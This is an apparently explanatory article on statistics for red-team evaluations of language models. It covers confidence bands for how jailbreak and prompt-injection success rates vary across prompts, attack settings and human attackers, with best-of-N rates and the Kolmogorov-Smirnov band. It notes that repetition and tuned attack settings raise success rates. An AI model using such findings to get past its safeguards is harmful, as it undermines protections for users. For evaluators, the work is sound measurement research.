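# Confidence bands for how harm rates vary across adversarial prompts

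## What a single harm rate averages over

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it misbehave. When the system is a language model, the attacker mostly writes adversarial prompts, such as a request for help with a crime placed inside a story or behind a false pretext. Testers count how often the model complies and tend to publish the result as one percentage. That percentage is an average over prompts, which can differ enormously in how well they work. A confidence band helps describe these differences. It is a pair of curves, one above and one below an estimate, between which a whole distribution plausibly lies. In this case, it is the distribution of the prompts' chances of success, from prompts that never work to those that nearly always do. Such bands are routine in statistics, but few red-team studies use them.

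### From one attempt to a harm rate

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Each run of a prompt is called an attempt, and a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the answer is harmful. A prompt's success probability, p, is the chance that an attempt yields a harmful answer. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by making n attempts and calculating the share that yielded harmful answers.

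With m prompts and n attempts each, the harm rate is the number of successes divided by m × n. Many authors call this the attack success rate, but others use that name for the best-of-N rate, which is the share of prompts that succeed at least once in N attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this second sense and shows how much the two rates can differ. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a prompt succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the same prompt with p = 0.01, that probability is 1% on one attempt and about 60% over 90 attempts.

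Published comparisons sometimes confuse the two quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) re-examines one in which an attack named Generation Exploitation scored 89% and a rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation was credited with a success on a prompt if any of 392 responses succeeded, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient had only one response per prompt. A prompt with p = 0.01 would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

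Either rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B, 100 times each. One judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that standard all 50 requests succeeded at least once. The other judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 25. In the study's single-response test, neither judge counted any.

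### Two hundred prompts, one percentage

In an invented example, a tester draws 200 prompts from a larger source and makes 50 attempts with each, for 10,000 attempts in all. The judge marks 400 answers as harmful, so the harm rate is 4%. The harmful answers are distributed across the prompts as follows.

| Successes in 50 attempts | Observed success rate | Number of prompts | Share of prompts at or below this rate |
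|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 160 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 24 | 92% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 8 | 96% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 8 | 100% |

None of the 200 prompts has an observed rate at or very near 4%. Eight prompts account for 320 of the 400 successes. If the developer made the model refuse those eight every time, the harm rate would drop to 0.8%.

Forty prompts, or 20%, succeeded at least once. If every prompt had p = 0.04, the expected share would be 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%. We would also expect fewer than one prompt, on average, to succeed seven or more times, but the tester found 16. Luck does not produce gaps this large, so the prompts must differ in how likely they are to succeed.

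The last column of the table is the empirical distribution. It estimates a function F, where F(t) is the share of prompts in the source whose success probability is at most t. The empirical distribution starts at 0.80 at t = 0, because four fifths of the tested prompts never succeeded. It steps up to 0.92 at t = 0.02 and to 0.96 at t = 0.14, then stays flat until t = 0.80, where it reaches 1, because no tested prompt had an observed rate between 14% and 80%.

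A prompt with an observed harm rate of zero may still have p above zero. If p = 0.01, for example, the prompt has a 60% chance of producing no harm in 50 attempts. The empirical distribution therefore differs from F because of chance in both which prompts the tester drew and how the attempts with each prompt turned out.

The harm rate equals the area between the curve and the horizontal line at height 1. For the table, this area is 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.66 = 0.04. Curves with very different shapes can have the same area above them, so the harm rate does not determine F.

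Two very different systems can both have a harm rate of exactly 4%. In a uniform system, every prompt has p = 0.04, so F jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.04. In an all-or-nothing system, 4% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so F is 0.96 from t = 0 until it reaches 1 at t = 1. Over 50 attempts, 87% of prompts succeed at least once against the uniform system, compared with 4% against the all-or-nothing one. An attacker can get any prompt through the uniform system by repeating it, after 25 attempts on average, and the developer has no particular prompts to block. Repetition doesn't help against the all-or-nothing system, where the developer has to find the 4% of prompts that succeed.

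A test with one attempt per prompt cannot tell these two systems apart. For either system, a randomly drawn prompt succeeds on its one attempt with probability 0.04, so the results have the same distribution however many prompts the tester draws. Each prompt's observed rate can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes of single-sample evaluation. Learning anything about the shape of F requires repeated attempts with the same prompt.

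### How uneven real prompts are

The invented figures resemble what testers find when they repeat attempts. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, used GPT-4o to write 384 attacks on a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o, and ran each attack 50 times. Most attacks had success rates near zero, and a smaller group succeeded much more often. They point out that a single-try test estimates the mean of this distribution, so two sets of attacks can score the same on that test even if one contains far more attacks that work reliably. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also treat p as varying from prompt to prompt, to forecast success over many more attempts than anyone has made.

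Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on the model Llama 3.1 8B. The judge marked only 5.9% of all answers as full compliance, yet 32% of the prompts drew more than one verdict over their 20 runs. Some of those prompts only moved between refusal and partial compliance, and the runs covered four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is), so the 32% is not a best-of-20 harm rate. Still, for about a third of the prompts, a single run would not have been enough to tell how the model behaves. Larsen also sorted the prompts by keyword and found 45.9% compliance among the 112 requests for copyrighted text, which suggests that an overall rate can depend heavily on how many prompts of one sort the test contains.

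The closest real example of the equal-mean contrast comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 output settings of Llama 2 chat models. The average single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But as temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically zero to a small chance of success. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 therefore rose, which a tester tracking only the average would have missed.

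Developers sometimes report attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario, a scenario being one test situation that the attacker tries repeatedly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives both rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. In a browser test without extra safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the 29 successes fell in 10 of 110 scenarios. In a coding test, also without extra safeguards, 2.68% of attempts against another model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded, and the successes were spread over 27 of 40 scenarios.

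The attempt rates are nearly identical, but the scenario rates are 9% in the browser test and 68% in the coding test. Much of that gap comes from the number of tries per scenario, which was 10 in the browser test and 200 in the coding test. If all scenarios within a test had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, about 26 browser scenarios and practically all 40 coding scenarios would have had at least one success. The actual counts were much lower, as would happen if successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. These rates describe a product more than a single model, since Anthropic's safety filters passed some requests to older models, and 21 of the 29 browser successes came through those models.

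Harm rates also vary with the settings under which an attack is run. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack against the model Mistral-7B under 36 settings. The success rate averaged 16% across the settings and reached 81% in the most successful one, and each of the 100 test prompts succeeded under at least one setting. They want researchers to publish the results for every setting tried, which is similar to asking for F.

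An error bar on the harm rate does not show how the rate varies across prompts. The same Anthropic document gives Fable 5.1 a harmless-response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, on single harmful requests sent without a system prompt. Such a margin describes uncertainty in the average, and would be compatible with a system that fails equally often on every prompt or one that always fails on some prompts and never on others. Variation between prompts does affect how wide the margin should be. In the invented example, treating the 10,000 attempts as independent gives 4% plus or minus 0.4 points, whereas treating the 200 prompts as the sampled units gives plus or minus 2.2 points.

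### Coverage, and the trouble with choosing a threshold late

The empirical distribution comes from 200 prompts, and another 200 from the same source would have produced a somewhat different curve. Statisticians express this uncertainty through coverage. If the test were repeated many times with fresh prompts, and an interval computed by the same method each time, the method's coverage would be the share of those intervals that contain the true value. A 95% interval comes from a method with coverage of at least 95%, exactly or to a good approximation.

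A pointwise interval has that property for one quantity chosen in advance. Suppose the tester in the invented example had decided beforehand to report the share of prompts with p above one half. Eight of the 200 prompts qualify, or 4%. The observed rates are all either 80% or at most 14%, so there is practically no doubt about which side of one half each prompt falls on. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a valid interval of 2.0% to 7.7%.

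A 95% interval for the share of prompts above a threshold loses its coverage guarantee if the reader chooses the threshold after looking at the curve. For example, a reader might notice that 8% of prompts have an observed rate above 10%, find this alarming, and compute an interval for that share using the same formula. The share may look high because the source contains many vulnerable prompts, or because this sample happened to include too many. A reader who looks for the most striking threshold will more often pick one where the sample share is far from the true share than a reader who chooses before seeing the data, and the interval is most likely to miss at those thresholds.

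If ten thresholds each have a pointwise interval that misses 5% of the time, the chance that at least one interval misses is between 5% and 50%. It would be 40% if the misses were independent, but they are not, because neighbouring thresholds count mostly the same prompts. The exact chance depends on F, which is unknown.

This problem arises wherever statisticians estimate a curve, and the relevant results come from work unrelated to harm. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026), on scoring forecasts, describes the joint coverage of pointwise intervals as unknown and usually far below the nominal level. *Confidence bands for a log-concave density* (2020) gives the same expectation for pointwise 90% intervals, which should be narrower than a true band and cover the whole curve less than 90% of the time. For empirical distributions, *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity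 and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) computes an interval at each point from the binomial distribution of the count there, then uses simulation to adjust the level so that the intervals hold jointly. The reasoning requires only a curve and a random sample, so it applies to harm rates as long as the prompts are a random sample from their source.

A simultaneous band has the joint guarantee from the start. It consists of a lower curve L and an upper curve U, computed from the data, such that

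P( L(t) ≤ F(t) ≤ U(t) for every t from 0 to 1 ) ≥ 0.95.

*Improving Kernel-Based Nonasymptotic Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (2024) defines a band for an unknown function in the same form. The condition "for every t" is inside the probability, so the whole of F lies between the curves in at least 95% of repetitions. Whenever it does, the band is correct at any threshold the reader picks, before or after seeing the data. Coverage at any one point is therefore at least as high as coverage of the whole function, as *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) notes.

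*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that testers fix the number of attempts before they start, so that they cannot pick a flattering one afterwards. A tester could commit to a threshold in the same way. But the readers of a red-team report have not committed to one, and they are interested in different thresholds. One reader wants to know about prompts that work at all, and another about prompts that work most of the time. A simultaneous band, such as the classic Kolmogorov-Smirnov band for a distribution function, can be used for both thresholds with one set of data. At a threshold fixed in advance, the band is generally wider than the pointwise interval, because it must also hold at all the other thresholds.

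## Choosing the unit and the population the rate describes

A band around F is a claim about the source of the prompts, and not every tester wants to make that claim. A developer who reruns the same 200 prompts after every update may need only the model's harm rate on those prompts. A customer who expects other prompts of the same kind needs a rate for the source. In the invented example, both would estimate the rate at 4%, but the customer's margin of error is nearly ten times the developer's.

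*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates these two targets for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the set and "generalized accuracy" for performance across all questions of a similar kind. On a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population of questions.

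Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, bases the choice on whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. If it would, the differences between problems are not sampling noise. If the problems represent a population of tasks, a repeat would use new ones, and the differences between problems add to the error. The same distinction applies to estimating the whole distribution. For a fixed set, the target is the distribution of the 200 true success probabilities, and the only uncertainty comes from how the attempts turned out.

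### Two sources of error in the average

Let p̂ be the share of a prompt's n attempts that succeed. If the tester draws prompts at random from the source, p̂ varies because prompts have different success probabilities and because n attempts do not reproduce p exactly. The law of total variance adds the two effects:

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n.

Here Var(p) is the variance of the success probability across the source, E is an average over the source, and p(1 − p)/n is the variance of a share of n independent attempts. The harm rate averages p̂ over m independently drawn prompts, which divides the variance by m:

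Var(harm rate) = Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mn).

If the set of prompts is fixed, each prompt's p is a constant, so differences between prompts don't add to the variance. The Var(p)/m term drops out, leaving a variance of E[p(1 − p)]/(mn), where E is now the average over the m tested prompts.

In the 200-prompt example, the observed rates have a variance of 0.0250. Chance in the attempts contributes about 0.0003 of that, so the estimated Var(p) is 0.0247, and the estimated E[p(1 − p)] is 0.0138. Dividing Var(p) by 200 gives 0.000123, and dividing E[p(1 − p)] by 10,000 gives 0.0000014, so differences between prompts make up 99% of the variance for new prompts. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of 4%.

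| Variance used | What the interval describes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mn) | New prompts from the source | 1.8% to 6.2% |
| E[p(1 − p)]/(mn) | The 200 tested prompts | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| Pooled: 10,000 attempts treated as independent | Neither, unless all prompts are alike | 3.6% to 4.4% |

The pooled interval is too narrow for the harm rate on new prompts and too wide for the rate on the tested prompts. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(mn), where μ is the overall harm rate and mn is the total number of attempts. If p is the harm rate of a single prompt, μ(1 − μ) equals Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)], so pooling divides Var(p) by the total number of attempts. An interval for new prompts should divide Var(p) by the number of prompts, and an interval for the tested prompts should leave it out.

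The two systems with a 4% harm rate from the previous section are the extremes. In the uniform system, Var(p) is zero, so all three intervals are the same. In the all-or-nothing system, p(1 − p) is zero for every prompt. If 8 of 200 tested prompts always succeed, every rerun of the set gives exactly 4%, so the margin for the fixed set is zero, while the margin for new prompts is plus or minus 2.7 points. Ye makes the same point with a benchmark on which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

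### How far off pooled intervals are in practice

The best measurements of this error come from programming tests, which count correct solutions rather than harmful responses. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. The pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed set by a median factor of 1.96. In simulations based on three of the models, the nominal 95% pooled interval contained the average for the wider population only 60% to 72% of the time, but it almost always contained the average for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

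When a red team pools its attempts, it understates its uncertainty about new prompts, and the error grows with the number of attempts per prompt, n. Pooling makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is Var(p) divided by Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74, which with five runs per problem gives a factor of 2.0, close to what they measured. In the 200-prompt example ρ is lower, at 0.64, but with 50 attempts per prompt the factor is 5.7.

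Published error bars differ in which target they suit. *CodeLift* (2026), a study of training methods for coding models, estimates intervals for the gain of one method over others by resampling the software issues while holding the attempts fixed, so the intervals reflect variation between issues. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, estimates intervals for the average success rate by resampling the overall scores of five complete runs, so the intervals reflect variation between runs on one fixed set of tasks.

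The variance formula also shows how much extra attempts per prompt reduce the margin. With 200 prompts and one attempt each, the margin for new prompts in the example would be 2.7 points. Fifty attempts each reduce it to 2.2, and no number of attempts on those prompts would reduce it much further. Using the same 10,000 attempts on 10,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.4. But a single attempt per prompt gives no information about the shape of F, and good prompts can take a lot of work to write.

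Zhou and colleagues balance these costs for a tester who cares only about the average. Their formula for the best number of attempts per prompt is √[(E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an attempt)]. If a prompt costs as much as 100 attempts, the best number in the example is seven or eight.

### Defining the source and the success

The term "new prompts" means little until the tester says where the prompts would come from. Chouldechova and colleagues propose specifying this with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define which answers count as harmful for a given request. The goal distribution gives the chance of drawing each harmful request. The conditions specify what the attacker knows, what resources they have, and any other constraints. The harm rate then estimates the chance that an attack succeeds under that model.

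The tested prompts can represent the goal distribution poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities that Chu and colleagues had used to compare attacks, and judged that complying would clearly break the relevant OpenAI policy for only one. They judged seven to be borderline and two clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something. More attempts or more prompts of this kind would narrow the interval around a rate that has little to do with harm. The judge can likewise represent the success criteria poorly, which is a separate problem.

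The goal distribution also determines whether two categories of harm are comparable. If a tester samples requests about crime and about adult content from real use of a product, a difference in harm rates describes what happens in that product. If the tester writes the requests by hand, the rates may differ only because the requests in one category are harder.

In this framework the unit is the goal, the plain harmful request before an attacker rewrites it. A set of 200 prompts made by rewriting each of 20 requests ten times has only 20 goals. If rewrites of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, the relevant m for a claim about new goals is much closer to 20 than to 200.

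A tester must also decide what to record for each goal. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which set a best-of-392 rate against a single-attempt rate, went wrong at this step. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the original experimenters optimised an attack over 500 steps for each request and tested only the last version, so the average estimates E[p]. The 392 answers for Generation Exploitation came from 49 output settings, with eight answers under each, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Apart from a modest loss when the scoring model picks the wrong answer, this estimates the average over requests of

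1 − (1 − p₁)⁸(1 − p₂)⁸ … (1 − p₄₉)⁸,

where each p is the success probability under one setting. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 chances, using that many of the 500 versions it produced along the way.

They also sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attacks in the original comparison scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The judges were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, much of an attack's apparent strength could come from the number of tries.

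Temperature belongs in the threat model for a similar reason. As the previous section described, raising it changed individual prompts' success probabilities while their average stayed near 20%. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 drop to p = 0.9 and the 80 rise to p = 0.025. The single-attempt rate is 20% both times, but the best-of-49 rate goes from 20% to 77%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the flat average in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but the average for the 7-billion-parameter version rose more clearly with temperature. A distribution F measured at one temperature may be wrong for another, even if the averages agree.

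### Attack settings as units

Many attacks have parameters, and a tester can treat each setting of those parameters as a unit with its own success rate. Maple and colleagues did this for two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on the same 100 harmful requests. They report the mean rate across settings, the rate for the best setting, and union coverage, which is the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting.

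| Attack and model | Settings | Mean | Best | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues measure how unrepresentative the best setting is by subtracting the mean rate from the best rate and dividing by the best rate. The result is between 0.80 and 0.86 for bijection learning on all three models, and 0.43 and 0.31 for PAIR. A capable attacker may use the best setting, and Maple and colleagues accept that its rate is worth reporting. They point out that an attacker can also switch settings when one fails, and that a developer who defends only against the best setting may leave other requests exposed.

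The full results for bijection learning on Mistral-7B give an empirical distribution of success rates over 36 settings. Fifteen settings never succeeded, and five more succeeded on 1% or 2% of requests. Ten succeeded on 12% to 28%, and six on 49% to 81%. Those six all share the same value of one parameter. They average 66%, while the other 30 average 6%. The overall mean of 16% therefore depends heavily on how many values of that parameter the researchers tested. If they had tested more values near the successful one, the mean could have been much higher with no change in the model or the attack.

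A grid of settings is usually a fixed set. It can support a claim about settings in general only if the researcher names a distribution over settings and samples from it. Maple and colleagues ask authors to state the distribution behind any mean they report.

The best of the 36 settings was chosen on the same 100 requests used to score it, so it will tend to do somewhat worse on new requests. Union coverage reflects both the variety of settings and the number of tries. In the bijection tests, the researchers tried each setting once per request, which gave the attack 36 chances to succeed on each request. Some of the rise from 81% to 100% might have occurred if they had run the best setting 36 times. Separating the two effects would take repeated runs of the same setting. The researchers also tested only small, open models, not the leading commercial ones.

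### Attackers as units

In human red teaming, people often write a new prompt for each attempt. Each prompt is then tried only once (n = 1), which is too few trials to estimate its success probability. However, a tester can estimate the success rate of an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts, although that rate may change as the attacker learns.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants made 271,588 attempts, an average of 585 each, and 8,648 succeeded. They saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The success rate is 3.2% if the denominator is attempts and 12.8% if it is submissions.

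In that competition, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful had about the same share of the successes. A pooled rate weights each person by their number of attempts, so it describes a typical attempt. It can be far from the average of people's individual rates, which describes a typical participant. Suppose 10 persistent attackers make 1,000 attempts each and succeed 2% of the time, while 90 others make 10 attempts each and succeed 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 3.5%, but the average of the attackers' rates is 18.2%.

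Uneven participation also reduces the effective number of attackers. If attacker i makes a share wᵢ of the attempts, differences between attackers contribute Var(p) × Σwᵢ² to the variance of the pooled rate, where p is now an attacker's success probability. If all 464 participants were equally active, Σwᵢ² would be 1/464. When 50 people make 88% of the attempts, it is at least 1/64, so for this part of the variance the 464 participants are equivalent to at most 64 equally active ones.

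The competition's published intervals are much narrower than that would suggest. For scenarios in which agents used software tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. Their intervals for the three types of scenario are about as wide as pooling would give if there were some 210,000 independent attempts in total. But the attempts were not independent, and the researchers found groups of nearly identical successful attacks. In each of the four groups with the widest reach, one person contributed every attack. One person's template accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in their curated sample, across 21 scenarios.

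If the claim is about new attackers facing new scenarios, the number of attackers and the number of scenarios both limit its precision. Thousands more attempts by the same people on the same 41 scenarios would do little to improve it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the headline figure is again a pooled rate, about 3.4%. Effort was also concentrated in an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), where about 15% of the participants made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. By the calculation above, all the participants together were equivalent to less than a quarter as many equally active attackers. Participants rated their own success on a five-point scale, and the ratings clustered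 at the two ends, with about 35% of attacks counted as successful.

These figures mostly measure how much each person attacked, but a distribution F over attackers requires knowing how often each one succeeded. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) comes closer, with results from a contest of 11 tasks. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active, and about 56% never solved a task. Over half of the active participants solved at least 10 tasks, and a third solved all 11. The median number of tasks solved was therefore at least 10 among active participants and zero among all registrants. Whether the inactive registrants belong in the population depends on the threat model. Including them helps predict what happens when a new contest opens, but is of little use for studying determined attackers. The contest also measured the share of tasks a person eventually solved, which can be much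 higher than the share of that person's attempts that succeeded.

Organisers rarely choose attackers at random. For the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all through an application process, and not all of them took part. They described themselves as anything from newcomers to full-time bug hunters, and most had attacked language models before. A rate averaged over such a group depends on the mix of experience the organisers chose. A tester could report a rate for each experience level, but each rate would then be based on fewer people.

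Small samples are a problem in many human studies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded. With about four attempts per person, each participant's observed rate is a very rough estimate of their success probability. Even if every attacker's success probability were known exactly, the band would be wide if there were few attackers. With 40 attackers drawn at random, a 95% Kolmogorov-Smirnov band extends about 21 percentage points either side of the empirical distribution. If 10 of the 40 succeed on more than half their attempts, the share of such attackers in the population could be from about 4% to 46%.

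## Building a Kolmogorov-Smirnov band

The 21-point margin for 40 attackers in the previous section came from a formula that depends only on the number of sampled units and the confidence level, not on the harm rate or the shape of F. The formula also works for prompts if the tester draws them independently from the source and knows each prompt's p exactly. In practice, nobody knows p exactly. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with trained policies and new tasks in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that exact success rates would reduce the problem to ordinary estimation from a random sample, but real rates come from a finite number of runs. This section treats observed rates as exact, and a later section corrects for their noise.

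### The largest gap

Let F̂(t) be the empirical distribution, the share of tested prompts with p at most t. The largest gap between it and the true distribution is

D = max over t of |F̂(t) − F(t)|.

A tester can't compute D because F is unknown. But if D is at most some number e, then F lies between the curves F̂ − e and F̂ + e at every t. These curves therefore form a 95% simultaneous band if the tester chooses e so that D exceeds it in at most 5% of samples.

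We can find e without knowing F because D has the same distribution for every continuous F. MIT's lecture notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) prove this with random numbers. Suppose we generate each prompt's p by picking a number u at random between 0 and 1 and taking the smallest t for which F(t) is at least u. The resulting values of p have distribution F. In the all-or-nothing system, for example, any u up to 0.96 gives p = 0 and any larger u gives p = 1.

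Under this scheme, a prompt's p is at most t exactly when its u is at most F(t). So F̂(t) is the share of the m random numbers that are at most F(t), and the gap at t is the difference between that share and F(t). If F is continuous, F(t) takes every value between 0 and 1 as t increases, so D is the largest gap between the empirical distribution of m uniform random numbers and the straight line it estimates. The distribution of D therefore doesn't depend on F, and statisticians can tabulate it once for each m.

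Harm distributions are often not continuous, because many prompts may have the same p, such as zero, and F jumps there. F(t) then skips some values between 0 and 1, so D is a maximum over fewer values, which can make it smaller but not larger than in the continuous case. The band remains valid but contains F more often than its confidence level requires.

The two systems with a 4% harm rate are extreme cases. In the uniform system, every prompt has p = 0.04, so F̂ equals F in every sample and D is always zero. In the all-or-nothing system, D is the error in the estimated share of prompts that always succeed. With 200 prompts, that error is below about 2.7 percentage points in 95% of samples, but the general formula allows for 9.6.

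### The inequality and its constant

The formula comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for every F and every m:

P(D > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for e gives the half-width of a 95% band:

e = √(ln 40 / 2m) ≈ 1.358/√m.

Kolmogorov worked out in 1933 how D behaves for a continuous F as the sample grows without limit, but real samples are finite. In *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*, Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) derived a bound for any sample size. They used it to prove their main result, that in large samples essentially no other estimator of F has a smaller worst-case error than F̂. Their bound was C exp(−2me²), where C is a constant they did not specify. It shows that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but computing a half-width from it requires a value for C.

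Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured in 1958 that C could be 1 for the one-sided gap, which counts only places where F̂ is above F. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved this for bounds of at most one half, which cover all the usual confidence levels. The two-sided version with constant 2 follows without restriction. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removed the restriction from the one-sided version.

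Neither constant can be lower. *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant* (Dudley, 2011) explains the two-sided case using Kolmogorov's limit. For large m and continuous F, the probability that D exceeds e approaches 2 exp(−2me²) minus a series of corrections, which total less than one in a million at the 95% level.

The one-sided version is useful to a developer who worries only about underestimating how vulnerable a system is. Its half-width is √(ln 20 / 2m), or 8.7 points for 200 prompts. With 95% confidence, the share of prompts above any threshold is at most 8.7 points higher than the observed share, at all thresholds at once. The developer has to choose the one-sided or two-sided version before seeing the data.

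### From a sample to a band

A tester can build the two-sided band in five steps.

1. Fix the number of prompts m, the confidence level and the attack settings.
2. Draw m prompts independently from the source.
3. Find each prompt's success probability, and compute F̂(t) as the share of prompts at or below t.
4. Compute e, which is 1.358/√m for 95% confidence.
5. Draw the lower curve at F̂(t) − e and the upper curve at F̂(t) + e, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

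The attack settings belong in step 1 because the inequality applies to one distribution fixed in advance. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses it with Massart's constant to bound an attack curve at every threshold, for one fixed choice of parameters. To cover a whole family of parameters at once, it uses a different bound, which widens as the family becomes more flexible. If a tester tries many settings on the same prompts and then draws an ordinary band for the best one, the inequality does not apply, because the results determined which setting was chosen.

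The table compares the half-width of the band with those of pointwise 95% intervals, computed by the usual normal approximation.

| Prompts (m) | Band, at every t | Pointwise, where F(t) = 0.5 | Pointwise, where F(t) = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.069 | 0.027 |
| 384 | 0.069 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

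Halving the half-width takes four times as many prompts. A band of plus or minus one point would take about 18,400.

Where F(t) is 0.5, the band is 39% wider than the pointwise interval, and matching the interval's precision would take 1.9 times as many prompts. These are modest increases for a band that covers every threshold. A tester could instead choose some thresholds in advance and divide the 5% equally among them, but with eight or more thresholds, the margins near the middle of the distribution would be wider than the band's.

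The band is three and a half times as wide as the pointwise interval where F(t) is 0.96. A proportion near 0 or 1 varies less from sample to sample than one near 0.5, so the pointwise interval is narrower there. The band has the same half-width everywhere, so it has to be wide enough for the middle, where F(t) is near 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single proportion, also ignores this difference in variance and gives the same 2 exp(−2me²) for one threshold chosen in advance. The band is therefore no wider than a Hoeffding interval for a single threshold, even though it covers all thresholds at once.

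For small samples, a tester can get a slightly narrower band by using the exact distribution of D instead of the inequality. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023), a study of how much tuning improves language models, calls the exact version a KS band and distinguishes it from the one based on the inequality. With 10 prompts, the exact half-width is 0.409 instead of 0.429. With 200 prompts, the two differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the simple formula is good enough.

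### What the band gives for 200 prompts

In the 200-prompt example, e is 0.096 and F̂(0) is 0.80, so the band at t = 0 runs from 0.704 to 0.896. This calculation treats the observed rates as exact.

The two systems with a 4% harm rate both fall outside the band at t = 0, where F is 0 for the uniform system and 0.96 for the all-or-nothing system.

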